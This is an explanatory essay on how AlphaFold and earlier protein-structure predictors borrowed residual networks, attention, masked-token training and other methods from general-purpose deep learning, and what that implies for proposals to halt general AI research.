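# How Narrow Scientific Models Depend on General-Purpose Deep Learning Research

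## What it means for a science model to depend on general AI research

AlphaFold is a series of neural networks, built by the London company Google DeepMind, that predict the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and, since 2024, of the molecules that attach to them. The networks do little else, but several of their techniques came from research on other tasks, such as translating text. The company's founders started it to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do almost any cognitive task at a human level. If work on general AI stopped, would models such as AlphaFold stop improving?

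The answer matters to people who favour "tool AI", meaning AI built to do bounded tasks for its users, over general autonomous systems. *Engineering the future*, a chapter of the physicist Anthony Aguirre's essay *Keep The Future Human*, argues that humanity can refuse AGI and still get almost everything it wants from AI tools, though some cures would take longer to arrive. *A song for a better future with AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives AlphaFold as an example of such a tool. If these tools depend on methods that only general AI research supplies, halting that research would do more harm than the delay Aguirre concedes.

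### Proteins and their shapes

A protein is a chain of amino acids, small molecules that come in twenty kinds. Biologists write the chain as a string of letters, the amino-acid sequence, and call each link a residue. Chains are hundreds and sometimes thousands of residues long. They fold, so two residues far apart along the chain can end up side by side, as Rennie and Oliver explain in *Emerging frontiers in protein structure prediction following the AlphaFold revolution* (2025). The folded shape does much to determine which molecules a protein can bind, which reaction an enzyme speeds up, and where a drug might fit.

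Determining a single protein structure by experiment takes months to years, according to *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021), which described AlphaFold 2. Reading a protein's sequence, however, has become cheap. When the paper appeared, biologists knew billions of protein sequences but had structures for only about 100,000 distinct proteins. The structures go into the Protein Data Bank (PDB), a public archive that dates from 1971 and now holds more than 200,000 entries, with more than one entry for some proteins.

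Sequences also carry indirect evidence about shape. Suppose two residues with opposite charges touch in the folded protein. A mutation that flips the charge on one weakens the contact and may damage the protein, unless a second mutation flips the charge on the other. In the versions of the protein that survive evolution in different species, those two positions therefore tend to change together.

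Biologists infer which residues in a protein touch by collecting related sequences from many organisms, lining them up position by position in a multiple sequence alignment (MSA), and looking for columns that vary together. According to Rennie and Oliver, researchers formally proposed this in the 1990s and had limited success at first. The difficulty was that two residues may vary together without touching if both touch a third. Better statistical methods later separated the direct links from the indirect ones, but the approach still needs enough related sequences. Jumper and colleagues found that AlphaFold 2 becomes much less accurate when the alignment holds fewer than about 30 sequences, and that going beyond about 100 adds little.

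### How the field keeps score

A blind test gives the field a good defence against self-deception. Every two years since 1994, the organisers of CASP (the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction) have given out the sequences of proteins whose structures laboratories have just solved but not yet released, so no team can have trained its model on them. Teams submit predictions, and assessors compare these with the experimental structures.

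The global distance test (GDT) aligns the predicted structure with the experimental one as closely as possible, then measures the percentage of residues that fall within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their true positions. An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, and a carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide. The score is the average of the four percentages, so if 50, 70, 90 and 98 per cent of the residues fall within the four cut-offs, the prediction scores (50 + 70 + 90 + 98) / 4 = 77.

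The local distance difference test (lDDT) compares the predicted and true structures without overlaying them. For each pair of atoms within 15 ångströms of each other in the true structure, it checks whether the prediction preserves their distance to within 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 ångströms. It then averages the percentages of distances preserved at these four thresholds. Both scores run from 0 to 100, though some papers give lDDT as a fraction between 0 and 1.

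GDT and lDDT scores can differ for the same prediction. Suppose a protein has two rigid halves joined by a flexible hinge, and a prediction gets each half right but the angle between them wrong. No overlay fits both halves at once, so GDT for the whole chain drops sharply. The lDDT score barely changes, because most of the short distances it checks are within a single half.

### Training, weights and ablation

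A neural network is a long calculation with a great many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training sets these weights. During training, AlphaFold 2 takes a protein's sequence and its MSA and produces a structure, and a formula called the loss measures how far that structure is from the one in the PDB. An algorithm then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss, and the process repeats with another protein. Jumper and colleagues used about 10 million samples, which, given the size of the PDB, means they used the same proteins many times. Once training ends, anyone with the weights and the code can run the model without the original data or the computers used to train it.

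To find out what a component contributes, researchers perform an ablation: they take the component out, usually train the model again, and see how far the score falls. The results need careful reading, because one part of a system can cover for another. A related experiment by Jumper and colleagues, in which they withheld data from the finished models without retraining them, gives an idea of how badly a single removal can mislead. They ran the proteins of CASP14, the 2020 round, again while leaving out one or both of two large sequence collections, BFD and MGnify, that help to fill AlphaFold 2's alignments:

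| Collection left out | Fall in mean GDT |
|---|---|
| BFD | 0.4 |
| MGnify | 0.7 |
| both | 6.1 |

AlphaFold 2 can work without either collection, as the upper two rows show, provided that it keeps the other. The averages also cover a wide range of changes. Most proteins' scores barely changed, while a few moved by more than 20 points.

### What a science model can take from general AI work

Published methods are the easiest part of general AI research for builders of science models to reuse. AlphaFold 2, for example, was trained partly by filling in residues hidden in an alignment of protein sequences, a task its designers modelled on BERT, a language model that learned by filling in hidden words. Researchers can learn such a method from a paper alone, and the published method would remain available even if later research were halted.

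Science models can also use software and chips developed for more general purposes. Jumper and colleagues wrote their network with TensorFlow, Google's library for building neural networks of any sort, and trained it on 128 cores of the TPU v3, a Google chip with the same broad purpose. Training took about a week, plus four days of fine-tuning. A structural biology group could hardly have paid to design such a chip by itself. It benefits because other people also want to train large networks, though they need not be trying to build general AI.

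A science model depends more closely on general AI research when it reuses trained weights. Its developers take a network that somebody else has trained, on text for instance, and adapt it to their own problem, so their model builds on what the network has learned. They can do this only if the general model already exists and its owner releases it or sells access to it. AlphaFold 2 borrowed the BERT-style exercise but took no weights from BERT or any other language model. It did the exercise during its own training, on the same protein examples from which it learned structure.

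Science models also depend on general AI research for people and money, which are harder to trace than the other dependencies but may matter as much. Hassabis and Manyika (2024), in *AI will help us understand the very fabric of reality*, recall that DeepMind set out to build AGI and felt ready to take on open problems in science in 2016, after its program AlphaGo had beaten a world champion at the board game Go. Protein folding was at the top of its list. Hassabis co-founded the company and runs it, so this is the company's own account, but nobody disputes that an organisation with AGI as its goal paid for AlphaFold.

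The same organisation can also move its people to other work. Most of the original AlphaFold authors have gone to other projects inside the company, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind dismantles its AlphaFold team as key authors leave for Anthropic*, which follows a *Financial Times* report from the summer of 2026. Some of these projects use Gemini, Google's general language model, and others concern enzyme design, nuclear fusion or genomics. Nearly a quarter of the full-time DeepMind authors have left the company. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold 2, worked for a time on Google's coding models and then announced a move to Anthropic, a rival developer of general models. General AI work can therefore draw talent away from narrow science as well as fund it. How much the field loses is uncertain, but Randolph, in *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team*, expects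 the effect to be modest because researchers outside the company have already reproduced and extended much of the work.

### History, necessity and future dependence

People who say that AlphaFold "depends on" general AI research may mean any of three things: that the model used a method from that research, that nobody could have built it without that method, or that better models will need new methods from the same research. It is easy to prove the first claim and then mistakenly treat the other two as proven.

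A science model can be built using research from another field without needing that research. Suppose a team of seismologists trains a network to find small earthquakes in noisy recordings, and cleans the recordings with a filter that speech researchers published for use on telephone calls. It is true that the team used speech research to build the model. Later the team tries an old filter from radar work and finds 94 of every 100 earthquakes, compared with 95 using the speech filter. For practical purposes, then, it is false that the model needed the speech research.

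If every other filter had failed, the speech filter would have been necessary. But the team already has it and would keep it even if all speech research ended tomorrow. If the network misses earthquakes mainly because the region has only forty seismometers, the next improvement will come from adding another, so the claim of future dependence also fails. That claim would hold if the region had plenty of seismometers and the team had run out of ways to clean up their signals.

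Different claims need different evidence. To establish the history, it is usually enough to read the scientific papers and see what they cite. Necessity is much harder to establish, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the method. The closest test is an ablation, which removes one part of a design and measures the effect. But a team that had never had the part would have designed around the gap, so an ablation can make a borrowed method look more necessary than it was. It can also make a method look less necessary than it was if something else in the system does the same job, as happened with the two sequence collections.

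Saying that a science model needed general AI research is also a weaker claim than it sounds, because a model can have many necessary ingredients. *Starting at Go* (Rothman, 2023) describes AlphaFold as built on decades of experimental work on protein structures and on gradually developed statistical approaches, to which its makers added new neural-network methods. If all of these were indispensable, AlphaFold needed crystallographers as much as it needed neural-network research. That would not establish which of them is in short supply for the next model.

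How much a science model will need general AI research in the future depends on which problems remain unsolved and what is blocking progress on them. John Moult, a co-founder of CASP, said in 2020 that AlphaFold had "largely solved" structure prediction, but he was referring to the problem CASP was testing. Randolph reports that many proteins switch among several shapes as they work, and that researchers still struggle to predict those shapes or how other molecules will bind to them. Solving these problems may require a new kind of network or measurements that no laboratory has yet made, and we can't tell which from the history of AlphaFold 2.

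### General-purpose research and research on general AI

The phrase "general AI research" is also ambiguous. It can mean general-purpose deep learning research, which develops neural-network methods that are not tied to one application, whatever the researchers hope to do with them. It can also mean research on general AI, which tries to produce systems that are competent across most intellectual tasks. The two overlap, and a single company often does both.

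Research with a narrow purpose can produce a method with general uses, as it did with the transformer. This is a network design in which every element of a sequence can draw information from every other. Researchers mostly at Google published it in 2017 as a method for machine translation, a bounded task that a person can want to improve without wanting to build AGI. The design turned out to suit many other kinds of data, and both protein modellers and the companies that train large general language models adopted it. AlphaGo is the reverse case, in which a company pursuing AGI built a program that plays one board game.

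The effect of a halt would depend heavily on whether it banned only the training of very large general models or all neural-network research. A translation group could still invent and publish the next transformer under the first rule, but not under the second. Proposals for a halt vary a good deal in where they draw the line. Even the narrower rule might affect the group's budget, if its employer was funding the work in the hope of AGI.

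## Image-recognition networks in protein prediction, 2015–2019

Researchers in protein structure prediction first borrowed heavily from general-purpose deep learning in 2016, when a group in Chicago adapted a network designed to classify photographs. Biologists already knew how to make the adapted network's most important input, a table scoring how strongly any two positions in a protein depend on each other.

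### Coupling analysis

To separate direct links between residues from indirect ones, coupling analysis models the whole sequence at once instead of one pair at a time. For a protein of L residues, it gives every possible sequence a₁, a₂, … a_L a probability:

P(a₁, …, a_L) = (1/Z) × exp[ Σ hᵢ(aᵢ) + Σ Jᵢⱼ(aᵢ, aⱼ) ]

The first sum runs over positions and the second over pairs of positions. hᵢ(a) is high if position i favours amino acid a, and Jᵢⱼ(a, b) is high if a at position i is compatible with b at position j. Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. A program adjusts the h and J values until the model reproduces the frequencies of each amino acid and each pair of amino acids in the alignment as closely as possible.

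Physicists call this formula the Potts model and use it to describe magnets, in which each atom affects others. *Fast and Accurate Multivariate Gaussian Modeling of Protein Families* explains that the maximum-entropy principle justifies using the model for proteins. The principle is to choose the probability distribution that matches the observed frequencies with the fewest further assumptions.

If residue A touches B and B touches C, the model can account for the correlation between A and C through the other two pairs, so the J values for A and C stay near zero. To get a single score for each pair, the program CCMpred squares the pair's J values, adds them up and takes the square root.

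A shortage of sequences held this method back for about a decade. AlQuraishi (2019), in *AlphaFold at CASP13*, dates the basic approach to 1999, when researchers could test it only in simulation because known protein families were too small. It began to work on real proteins around 2009, after the number of known sequences had grown exponentially. The scores are noisy, but they do reflect real contacts. Neuwald and Altschul (2018), in *Statistical investigations of protein residue direct couplings*, found a highly significant correlation between the two across thirty protein superfamilies.

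A small invented example shows the difficulty. Take a protein of five residues, far too short for a real analysis, and suppose that it bends back on itself so that residue 1 touches 5 and residue 2 touches 4. Coupling analysis might give these scores:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | – | – | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| **2** | – | – | – | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| **3** | 0.2 | – | – | – | 0.2 |
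| **4** | 0.5 | 0.4 | – | – | – |
| **5** | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 | – | – |

The dashes mark each residue's pairing with itself and with its immediate neighbours. These pairs are always close, so they give no information about the fold. Researchers leave out more pairs when they work with real proteins. *Evolutionary Analyses of Sequence and Structure Space Unravel the Structural Facets*, for instance, considers only pairs at least five positions apart.

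The crudest way to read a contact map from the table is to pick the highest scores. If we expect two contacts, we pick 1–5, which is right, and 1–4, which is wrong. The real contact 2–4 comes third. Lowering the cut-off to 0.4 would include it, but the false contact would remain.

### Residual networks

A convolutional network processes an image by sliding small filters across it. Each filter combines the values in a patch, often three pixels by three, into one new value, using the same weights everywhere in the image. The next layer does the same with the results, so later layers can respond to larger patterns. By 2015, researchers had found that adding layers beyond a certain depth made networks worse, even though the extra layers should have helped.

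*Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) showed that deeper networks made more errors than shallower ones even on the training images. This ruled out overfitting, in which a network matches its training examples too closely and fails on new ones, as the cause. The result was surprising because a deep network can in principle always match a shallow one by using the same layers plus extra layers that pass their input on unchanged, but training did not find that solution.

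The team, at Microsoft Research, added a skip connection, which carries the input of each small block of layers around the block and adds it to the output:

y = x + F(x)

Here x is the block's input and F(x) is what its layers, usually two or three, calculate. If the best output is x itself, training only has to push the weights in F towards zero, whereas without the skip connection the layers would have to learn to reproduce x. If the best output is a slightly altered x, F has to learn only the alteration. Kaiming He and colleagues proposed this as a hypothesis and supported it with the finding that trained blocks tended to make small changes.

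The skip connections in their main comparison added no weights, so they could test networks of the same size with and without them. The table gives the percentage of photographs that each network misclassified in ImageNet, a collection sorted into 1,000 classes:

| Layers | Without skip connections | With skip connections |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 27.94 | 27.88 |
| 34 | 28.54 | 25.03 |

Skip connections made almost no difference to an 18-layer network, but they cut the error of a 34-layer network by 3.5 percentage points, making it more accurate than the 18-layer one. The team then trained a 152-layer network and won the 2015 ImageNet classification contest with an entry that combined several networks.

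### A contact map as an image

Nine months after that paper, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2016) applied residual networks to proteins in *Accurate De Novo Prediction of Protein Contact Map by Ultra-Deep Learning Model*. An L-by-L table of coupling scores, like a photograph, is a grid of numbers in which the surrounding cells help to interpret each cell. Predicting contacts therefore resembles labelling every pixel of an image.

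Contact maps resemble photographs only partly. Vision researchers often resize photographs to a standard size, but a contact map must keep one cell for each pair of residues. Contacts also make up less than 2 per cent of pairs, so a network that always predicted "no contact" would be useless despite being right more than 98 per cent of the time.

Wang and colleagues joined two residual networks. The first worked along the chain, using the amino acids found at each position in related proteins and predictions of each residue's local shape and exposure to water. The second worked on the L-by-L table. For each pair of residues, it combined the first network's output with CCMpred's coupling score and a few other measures. It predicted the probability that the two residues were in contact, meaning their β-carbons (the first carbon atom of each side chain) lay within 8 ångströms of each other.

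In the five-residue example, such a network could correct the mistake. When a chain doubles back on itself, its contacts form a diagonal line across the table, here through the cells 1–5 and 2–4. A network trained on thousands of known structures can learn this pattern. It could then raise the probability of 2–4 because the score for 1–5 is so high, and lower that of 1–4, which is off the line. With 1 for a contact, the map becomes:

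| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | – | – | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **2** | – | – | – | 1 | 0 |
| **3** | 0 | – | – | – | 0 |
| **4** | 0 | 1 | – | – | – |
| **5** | 1 | 0 | 0 | – | – |

Coupling analysis alone cannot do this, because it uses one protein family at a time and has no information about contact patterns in other families.

For the tests, Wang and colleagues removed from the training data any protein more than 25 per cent identical in sequence to a test protein. They compared their network with CCMpred and with MetaPSICOV, the best contact predictor at CASP11, which fed coupling scores and other features into a two-layer neural network. Each method named its L most likely contacts between residues at least 24 positions apart. The table gives the fraction that were correct:

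| Test proteins | CCMpred | MetaPSICOV | Residual network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 families from the Pfam database | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.74 |
| 105 from CASP11 | 0.23 | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| 76 hard targets from CAMEO, a weekly blind test | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.42 |
| 398 membrane proteins | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.47 |

The residual network was more than twice as accurate as CCMpred on every test set except the Pfam families. Many Pfam families have large alignments, so coupling analysis already did fairly well on them.

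Better contact predictions also gave better structures. The team passed the predictions to an existing program that builds a three-dimensional model to fit them. They counted a fold as correct if the best of five models scored above 0.6 on the TM-score, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well the overall shape matches. The residual network's contacts gave correct folds for 203 of the 579 proteins in the last three sets, compared with 79 for MetaPSICOV and 62 for CCMpred.

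The structures of all these proteins were already known when the team ran the tests, so the method could have been partly tuned to the answers. From September 2016 the team therefore entered its server in CAMEO's live rounds. One target was a protein of 217 residues with only about 65 distinct relatives. The PDB contained the structure of a related protein, but that protein folds differently, and servers that used it as a template got the shape wrong. The Chicago server scored 0.71, and the next best server scored 0.48.

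### The first AlphaFold

According to AlQuraishi, the leading group at CASP12 in 2016 did not use deep networks extensively. By CASP13 in 2018, they were widespread. *Prediction of interresidue contacts with DeepMetaPSICOV in CASP13* (Kandathil, Greener and Jones, 2019), for example, describes replacing MetaPSICOV's small network with a deep residual one. DeepMind entered for the first time at CASP13, with the first version of AlphaFold.

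*Improved protein structure prediction using potentials from deep learning* (Senior, Evans and colleagues, 2020) describes DeepMind's AlphaFold, which was built around a network of 220 residual blocks. The network predicted distances between residues, where most earlier networks had predicted contacts. For each pair of residues, it divided the range from 2 to 22 ångströms into 64 equal bins and assigned a probability to each. These probabilities contain much more information than a yes-or-no prediction of contact within 8 ångströms, including how uncertain the prediction is. The Chicago group's program RaptorX had already moved from contacts to distances, and AlQuraishi counts this change among the key ingredients of AlphaFold.

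The network also used dilated convolutions, whose filters read cells spaced apart. An ordinary three-by-three filter covers nine adjacent cells. With a spacing of eight, the same nine weights span a 17-by-17 area, so information can cross the table in fewer layers. AlphaFold's blocks cycled through spacings of 1, 2, 4 and 8. Dilation was familiar in deep learning but, as AlQuraishi notes, new to protein structure prediction.

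To turn the distances into a structure, Senior and colleagues converted each probability into a kind of energy by taking its negative logarithm. If the network gives one distance a probability of 0.5 and another 0.01, their energies are 0.7 and 4.6. The team drew a smooth curve through the values for each pair, added up the curves for all pairs, and corrected for the distances expected in any protein of that length. They also added terms for the backbone's angles and for atoms that came too close together.

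The program then looked for the shape with the lowest total energy. It described the chain by two angles per residue and used gradient descent to repeatedly shift all the angles slightly in the direction that lowered the energy. This works like training a network, except that the angles change and the weights stay fixed. Since one descent can get stuck in a poor shape, the team ran 5,000 for each protein, starting most of them from altered versions of the best shapes found so far.

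Earlier programs had mostly swapped short fragments of structure at random and kept the changes that helped. DeepMind also began CASP13 with this approach but switched to gradient descent partway through.

The system's accuracy depended mostly on the predicted distances. On 377 test proteins, the full system had an average TM-score of about 0.64, which fell to 0.27 when the team removed the distance term. Removing any of the other terms made only a slight difference.

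CASP13 included 43 protein domains (separately folding parts of a protein) for which the assessors judged that known structures were little or no help. AlphaFold reached a TM-score of at least 0.7 on 24 of them, and the next best group did so on 14. AlQuraishi estimated that progress at this CASP was roughly twice the recent rate, though he considered the problem far from solved. Predictions were often too coarse for drug discovery, and AlphaFold did badly on some proteins with few relatives.

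### The borrowed network and the biological data

In their later paper on AlphaFold 2, Jumper and colleagues write that researchers had long applied neural networks to protein structure, but that the networks had only recently improved predictions. They say the systems of this period exploited "the rapid improvement in computer vision systems" by converting an "image" of couplings into an "image" of distances.

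This settles the history, but it is less clear how much the field needed residual networks. When Wang and colleagues cut their network from 60 layers to 30, the accuracy of its most confident long-range predictions (the top L/10) fell by about 0.03. With nine layers, it fell by about 0.1. Kaiming He and colleagues had found that skip connections made almost no difference at 18 layers, so protein researchers could probably have trained the nine-layer version without them. If so, the residual design added roughly 0.1 to the accuracy of Wang's network. The full network beat MetaPSICOV by 0.18 on the same measure, so an ordinary convolutional network might have achieved a good part of that gain.

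Protein researchers could also have drawn on work other than the Microsoft paper. Another team had published highway networks, a similar design with adjustable skip connections, earlier in 2015. But highway networks and ordinary convolutional networks also came from general-purpose deep learning research, so protein researchers could have done without this particular paper more easily than without the field that produced it. The field did not have to be pursuing general AI to be useful to them, since the Microsoft team's main task was classifying photographs.

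The biological data mattered at least as much as the network's depth. Without CCMpred's scores, the Chicago network lost about 0.15 on ordinary soluble proteins and more on membrane proteins. AlphaFold used the same kind of evidence, with 484 coupling values for each pair of residues, and was trained on 29,427 protein domains with experimentally determined structures. Both teams took the design of an image-recognition network and trained it on evolutionary data and structures that biologists had collected over decades.

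## Attention and transformers in AlphaFold 2, 2017–2021

The first AlphaFold used an image-recognition network that passed information between nearby cells of a table, so evidence about two distant parts of a protein had to cross many layers before the network could combine it. AlphaFold 2, which DeepMind entered in CASP14 in 2020, used attention instead. Translation researchers had developed attention for sentences, and it lets any element of an input draw on any other in a single step.

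### Attention in translation

In the early 2010s, neural translation programs were usually recurrent, meaning they read a sentence one word at a time and updated a running summary after each word. By the end of a long sentence, the early words had little influence on the summary. *The Reality of Multi-Lingual Machine Translation* (2022) describes the early words as "forgotten" and dates the remedy, attention, to 2014. According to *Machine Learning* (2025), the first program to use attention was RNNSearch. For each word of the translation, it gave every word of the original sentence a weight and took a weighted average of the information about them, so a word at the start could count as much as one at the end.

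RNNSearch still processed the sentence word by word. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) introduced the transformer, which has no recurrent network and also uses attention within each sentence, so a computer can calculate all the attention weights at once.

For each element of the input, a transformer calculates three lists of numbers. The query represents the information the element needs, the key represents what it has to offer, and the value is what it passes on. If Q, K and V are tables with one row per element, the operation is:

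Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

QKᵀ holds the dot product of every query with every key, found by multiplying the numbers in matching positions and adding the results. Each query has d numbers. Softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total for that query, which gives positive weights that add up to one. Multiplying these weights by V gives the weighted averages.

In a simplified example, three residues have queries and keys of length four, and each residue's value is its electric charge. Residue 1 has the query (2, 0, 2, 0). The three keys are (0, 1, 0, 1), (1, 0, 0, 1) and (1, 0, 1, 0).

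| Residue | Value (charge) | Query 1 × key | Divided by √4 | e to that power | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 |
| 3 | −1 | 4 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 |

The result for residue 1 is (0.09 × 1) + (0.24 × 0) + (0.67 × −1) = −0.58. Most of the information comes from residue 3, whose negative charge makes it a plausible partner for the positive residue 1. The network repeats this calculation for residues 2 and 3, using their own queries. In a real network, the values are long lists of learned numbers that rarely have such a simple meaning.

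Dividing by √d keeps the weights from becoming too lopsided. Without it, residue 3 would have received 0.87 of the weight, and longer queries tend to make the imbalance worse. The older form of attention in RNNSearch scores each pair with a small neural network. *Attention Is All You Need* cites evidence that this form works better than unscaled dot products when d is large, but dot products are much faster because they can use highly optimised code for multiplying tables. A transformer also runs several attention operations in parallel, each with its own learned weights, so they can pick out different relationships.

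Attention suits proteins for the same reason that it suits long sentences: it can connect residues hundreds of places apart as easily as neighbours.

### The Evoformer

AlphaFold 2 starts with a protein's sequence, its MSA and, where they exist, the structures of a few related proteins. It keeps its working information in two tables. The MSA representation has a row for each related sequence and a column for each residue. The pair representation has a cell for every pair of residues. Each cell holds a list of learned numbers.

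A stack of 48 blocks called the Evoformer revises both tables. Ordinary attention, which compares every cell with every other, would take far too much computation for the pair table. DeepMind trained the network mostly on fragments of 256 residues, whose 65,536 pairs would require about 4.3 billion comparisons. Jumper and colleagues therefore used axial attention, a method from image processing in which each cell draws only on cells in its own row and then on cells in its own column, reducing the number of comparisons to about 34 million.

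Attention along a row of the MSA table combines information from different residues of one protein, while attention down a column compares the same position in different proteins. For row attention, the network adds a number from the pair table to each attention score. If the pair table already suggests that residues 12 and 90 touch, the network can give more weight to the link between them.

To pass information from the MSA table to the pair table, the network takes each pair of positions, multiplies the numbers for one by the numbers for the other within each sequence, and adds up the products over all the sequences. If the numbers are again charges, and four sequences have (+1, −1), (+1, −1), (−1, +1) and (−1, +1) at two positions, every product is −1 and the total is −4. If the sequences instead have (+1, −1), (+1, +1), (−1, +1) and (−1, −1), the products add up to 0. The total therefore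 shows which positions change together, as coupling analysis does, but the network learns which properties to compare. An earlier protein network did this only once, but AlphaFold 2 does it in every block, so the pair table is updated as the network revises the MSA table.

Each block also applies some geometry to the pair table. If residues i and k are 5 ångströms apart, and k and j are 6 ångströms apart, then i and j can be at most 11 ångströms apart. If the cells of the table break such rules, no real shape fits them. The triangle multiplicative update revises the cell for i and j using every possible third residue k. In simplified form, it adds this to the cell:

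Σₖ a(i, k) × b(j, k)

The network calculates a and b from the other two sides of the triangle. Triangle attention is a separate operation based on axial attention, which lets the cell for i and j draw on the cell for i and k because they share a row. Ordinary axial attention does not use the third side, from j to k, so AlphaFold 2 adds a number calculated from the cell for j and k to the attention score.

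Neither operation forces the distances to obey the rule. AlQuraishi, who reviewed the AlphaFold 2 paper before publication, writes in *The AlphaFold2 Method Paper* (2021) that many groups, including his own, had been trying to enforce such constraints mathematically. DeepMind instead made it easy for the three sides of a triangle to exchange information, and left the network to learn the constraint from examples. He considers this a good general way to build scientific knowledge into a network.

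### From tables to a structure

The first AlphaFold predicted distances and then ran a separate search for a shape that fitted them. AlphaFold 2 produces coordinates inside the network, in its structure module, so errors in the final shape can guide the training of every earlier part.

The structure module treats each residue as a rigid body with a position and an orientation. All residues start at the same point, and the module moves them over eight rounds, using the same weights each time. It doesn't have to keep the chain connected as it does so. In the Machine Learning Street Talk interview *He won a Nobel here for AlphaFold. Then he left* (2026), Jumper compares the first AlphaFold's method of twisting an intact chain to moving a robot arm with 900 joints. Letting the residues move independently allows the network to reach a good shape in a few steps. A penalty late in training discourages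 broken links. After prediction, a conventional physics program tidies the structure without improving its GDT or lDDT score.

To decide how residues should influence one another, the structure module uses invariant point attention. Leaving out some constants, the score between residues i and j before softmax is:

score(i, j) = qᵢ·kⱼ / √d + b(i, j) − γ × Σ (distance)²

The first term is ordinary attention, and b(i, j) comes from the pair table. For the last term, the network generates several query points and key points for each residue, placed relative to the residue's position and orientation. It then measures the distances between i's query points and j's key points. Greater distances reduce the attention weight, by an amount that depends on the learned number γ. Rotating the whole protein doesn't change these distances, so the calculation doesn't depend on the protein's orientation.

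The main training loss, frame-aligned point error, uses the same rigid bodies. For each residue, the training program aligns the residue's predicted position and orientation with the true ones, then measures how far every atom is from its true position. It caps very large errors and averages the results. The loss also differs between a protein and its mirror image, whereas a loss that compares only internal distances doesn't, because those distances are the same in both.

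After producing a structure, AlphaFold 2 feeds its results back into the network and runs it again, up to three more times, which Jumper and colleagues call recycling. This makes the network effectively four times as deep, and according to Machine Learning Street Talk's interview, it was appealing partly because it avoided the memory a deeper network would need. Some proteins benefit from the depth more than others. To see how predictions developed, the team attached a separately trained structure module to each Evoformer block. For the bacterial protein LmrP, the network found the final structure within a few blocks. For ORF8, a protein of the virus that causes COVID-19, it rearranged the parts several times and needed nearly all the blocks.

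### Hidden residues and self-distillation

DeepMind took masked-token training from the language model BERT. The method needs no human labels because the original sequence provides the correct answers. AlphaFold 2's training program hides or changes random residues in the alignment, and the network has to restore them. If a hidden residue tends to change together with one elsewhere in the chain, the network can use the visible residue to infer the hidden one, so it learns to find related positions without a formula such as the Potts model. Meanwhile, a team at Facebook was applying the same method to alignments in a separate network, one of the early protein language models.

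DeepMind also used a form of distillation to learn from sequences whose structures nobody had determined. Jumper and colleagues first trained a network on the PDB and used it to predict structures for 355,993 sequences. They kept the high-confidence predictions and trained a new network from scratch, drawing 75 per cent of its examples from these predictions and 25 per cent from the PDB.

The new network could improve by learning from the old network's predictions because its task was harder. The old network used the full alignments, while the new one had to predict the same structures from fragments of the protein and smaller samples of the alignment. Jumper and colleagues credit the idea to "noisy student" training, which researchers had developed for classifying images.

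### What DeepMind borrowed and what it invented

The table sorts the main parts of AlphaFold 2 by origin. "Adapted" means that DeepMind changed a published method to suit proteins.

| Part | Status | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| Attention with queries, keys and values | Borrowed | Machine translation |
| Axial attention on the MSA table | Adapted | Image processing, with added information from the pair table |
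| Products linking the MSA table to the pair table | Adapted | An earlier protein network |
| Triangle attention | Adapted | Axial attention, with the third side of the triangle added |
| Triangle multiplicative update | Invented | A cheaper replacement for triangle attention |
| Invariant point attention | Invented | Ordinary attention combined with three-dimensional points |
| Frame-aligned loss | Invented | The geometry of the protein backbone |
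| Recycling | Adapted | Computer vision |
| Filling in hidden residues | Adapted | BERT, a language model |
| Self-distillation | Adapted | Image classification |

Some of these labels are debatable. AlQuraishi thinks invariant point attention is probably the network's most novel operation, but that an earlier protein transformer seems to have inspired it. Even so, DeepMind took most of its general techniques from work on text and images, and most of its own inventions concern three-dimensional geometry, which translation programs don't need.

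AlphaFold 2's developers adopted some general-purpose methods soon after they were published. Jumper recalls building the attention-based part of the structure module in October 2018, sixteen months after *Attention Is All You Need* appeared. The finished system competed in CASP14 about three years after that paper.

AlphaFold 2 won CASP14 by a wide margin. On 87 protein domains, its median backbone error was 0.96 ångströms, compared with 2.8 for the next best of the 146 entries. This is a root-mean-square error over the 95 per cent of residues that fit best. With side chains included, the errors were 1.5 and 3.5 ångströms. Jumper and colleagues also tested the network on 3,144 whole chains that were added to the PDB after the training data cutoff and had no close relatives in the training set. The median backbone error there was 1.46 ångströms, so the network's accuracy wasn't specific to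 the contest proteins.

### How much the parts mattered

Jumper and colleagues trained versions of AlphaFold 2 with parts missing and compared each with the average of three complete networks. They tested them on the CASP14 domains and on 2,261 newer chains with little resemblance to known structures. Jumper gave approximate figures for some of these ablations in the Machine Learning Street Talk interview:

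| Change to the network | Fall in GDT |
|---|---|
| Pairwise statistics in place of the full alignment | 1 to 2 |
| No invariant point attention | 2 to 2.5 |
| No invariant point attention and no recycling | 12 to 15 |

He puts AlphaFold 2's lead over the first AlphaFold at about 30 points. Removing both invariant point attention and recycling reduced accuracy more than any other ablation, but the network still kept about half of that lead. So none of the parts the team removed was necessary to beat the first AlphaFold.

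The parts may have been important even though removing each one caused only a small loss in accuracy. AlQuraishi concludes from the published plots that removing either invariant point attention or recycling alone hardly changes accuracy, while removing both reduces it sharply. Accuracy fell in much the same way when the team withheld both of the large sequence collections. Jumper's explanation is that the team solved most problems in two ways because this worked better than solving them once. The ablations therefore can't show how much each part contributed to the 30 points.

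An average can also hide large effects on certain proteins. AlQuraishi points out that without masked-token training, accuracy falls substantially on proteins with few known relatives. The benefit disappears when a protein has no known relatives, because there are no other sequences to compare it with.

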